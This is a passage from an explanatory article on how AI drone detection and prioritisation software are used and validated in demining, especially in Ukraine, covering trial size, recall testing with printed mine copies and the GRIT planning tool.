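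Gasser (2024), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Offer Humanitarian Mine Action?*, asks readers whether they would walk on land declared safe by an unproven system that had been through only one or two trials. The size of each trial matters as much as the number of trials. By the 3/n rule applied to robot grasps, a detector that finds all 30 mines in a trial might miss one in ten in use. Even that perfect score could not show that the risk is lower than the 6.25 percent in the lane example, and the result would apply only to ground like the test site.

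Survey teams could measure recall locally. The plastic for a printed copy of the PFM-1 costs about a dollar, so a team could lay 50 copies on safe ground near the suspect field and fly the drone over them. If the software found 12, the team would know that its recall there was roughly 24 percent and that a scan showing no mines was weak evidence that the field was clear. The measured recall would still be somewhat too high, because the detectors in Karwandyar and colleagues' tests recognised copies slightly better than the inert mine.

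### How Ukraine uses AI

Ukraine has gone further than most countries towards accepting this kind of evidence. Its 2024 standard on land release recognises drone and satellite imagery, as Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *State standardization now recognizes the use of UAV and satellite imagery*. Donors have paid for drones with software that identifies and maps mines, and the American data company Palantir is helping with analysis and planning.

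The government also uses software to decide which areas to clear first. According to UNMAS, an automated tool called GRIT (Ground Rehabilitation through Innovation Technologies) helped produce the country's demining plan for 2026. It combines layers of data to estimate the benefits of clearing each area, such as restored farm production or access to services.

A ranking tool needs a lower standard of proof than a detector used to declare land safe. If GRIT ranks a field too low, the field stays closed for longer, but nobody has told the farmer that it is free of mines. The delay can still be dangerous, because a farmer who depends on the field may start ploughing before the deminers arrive.
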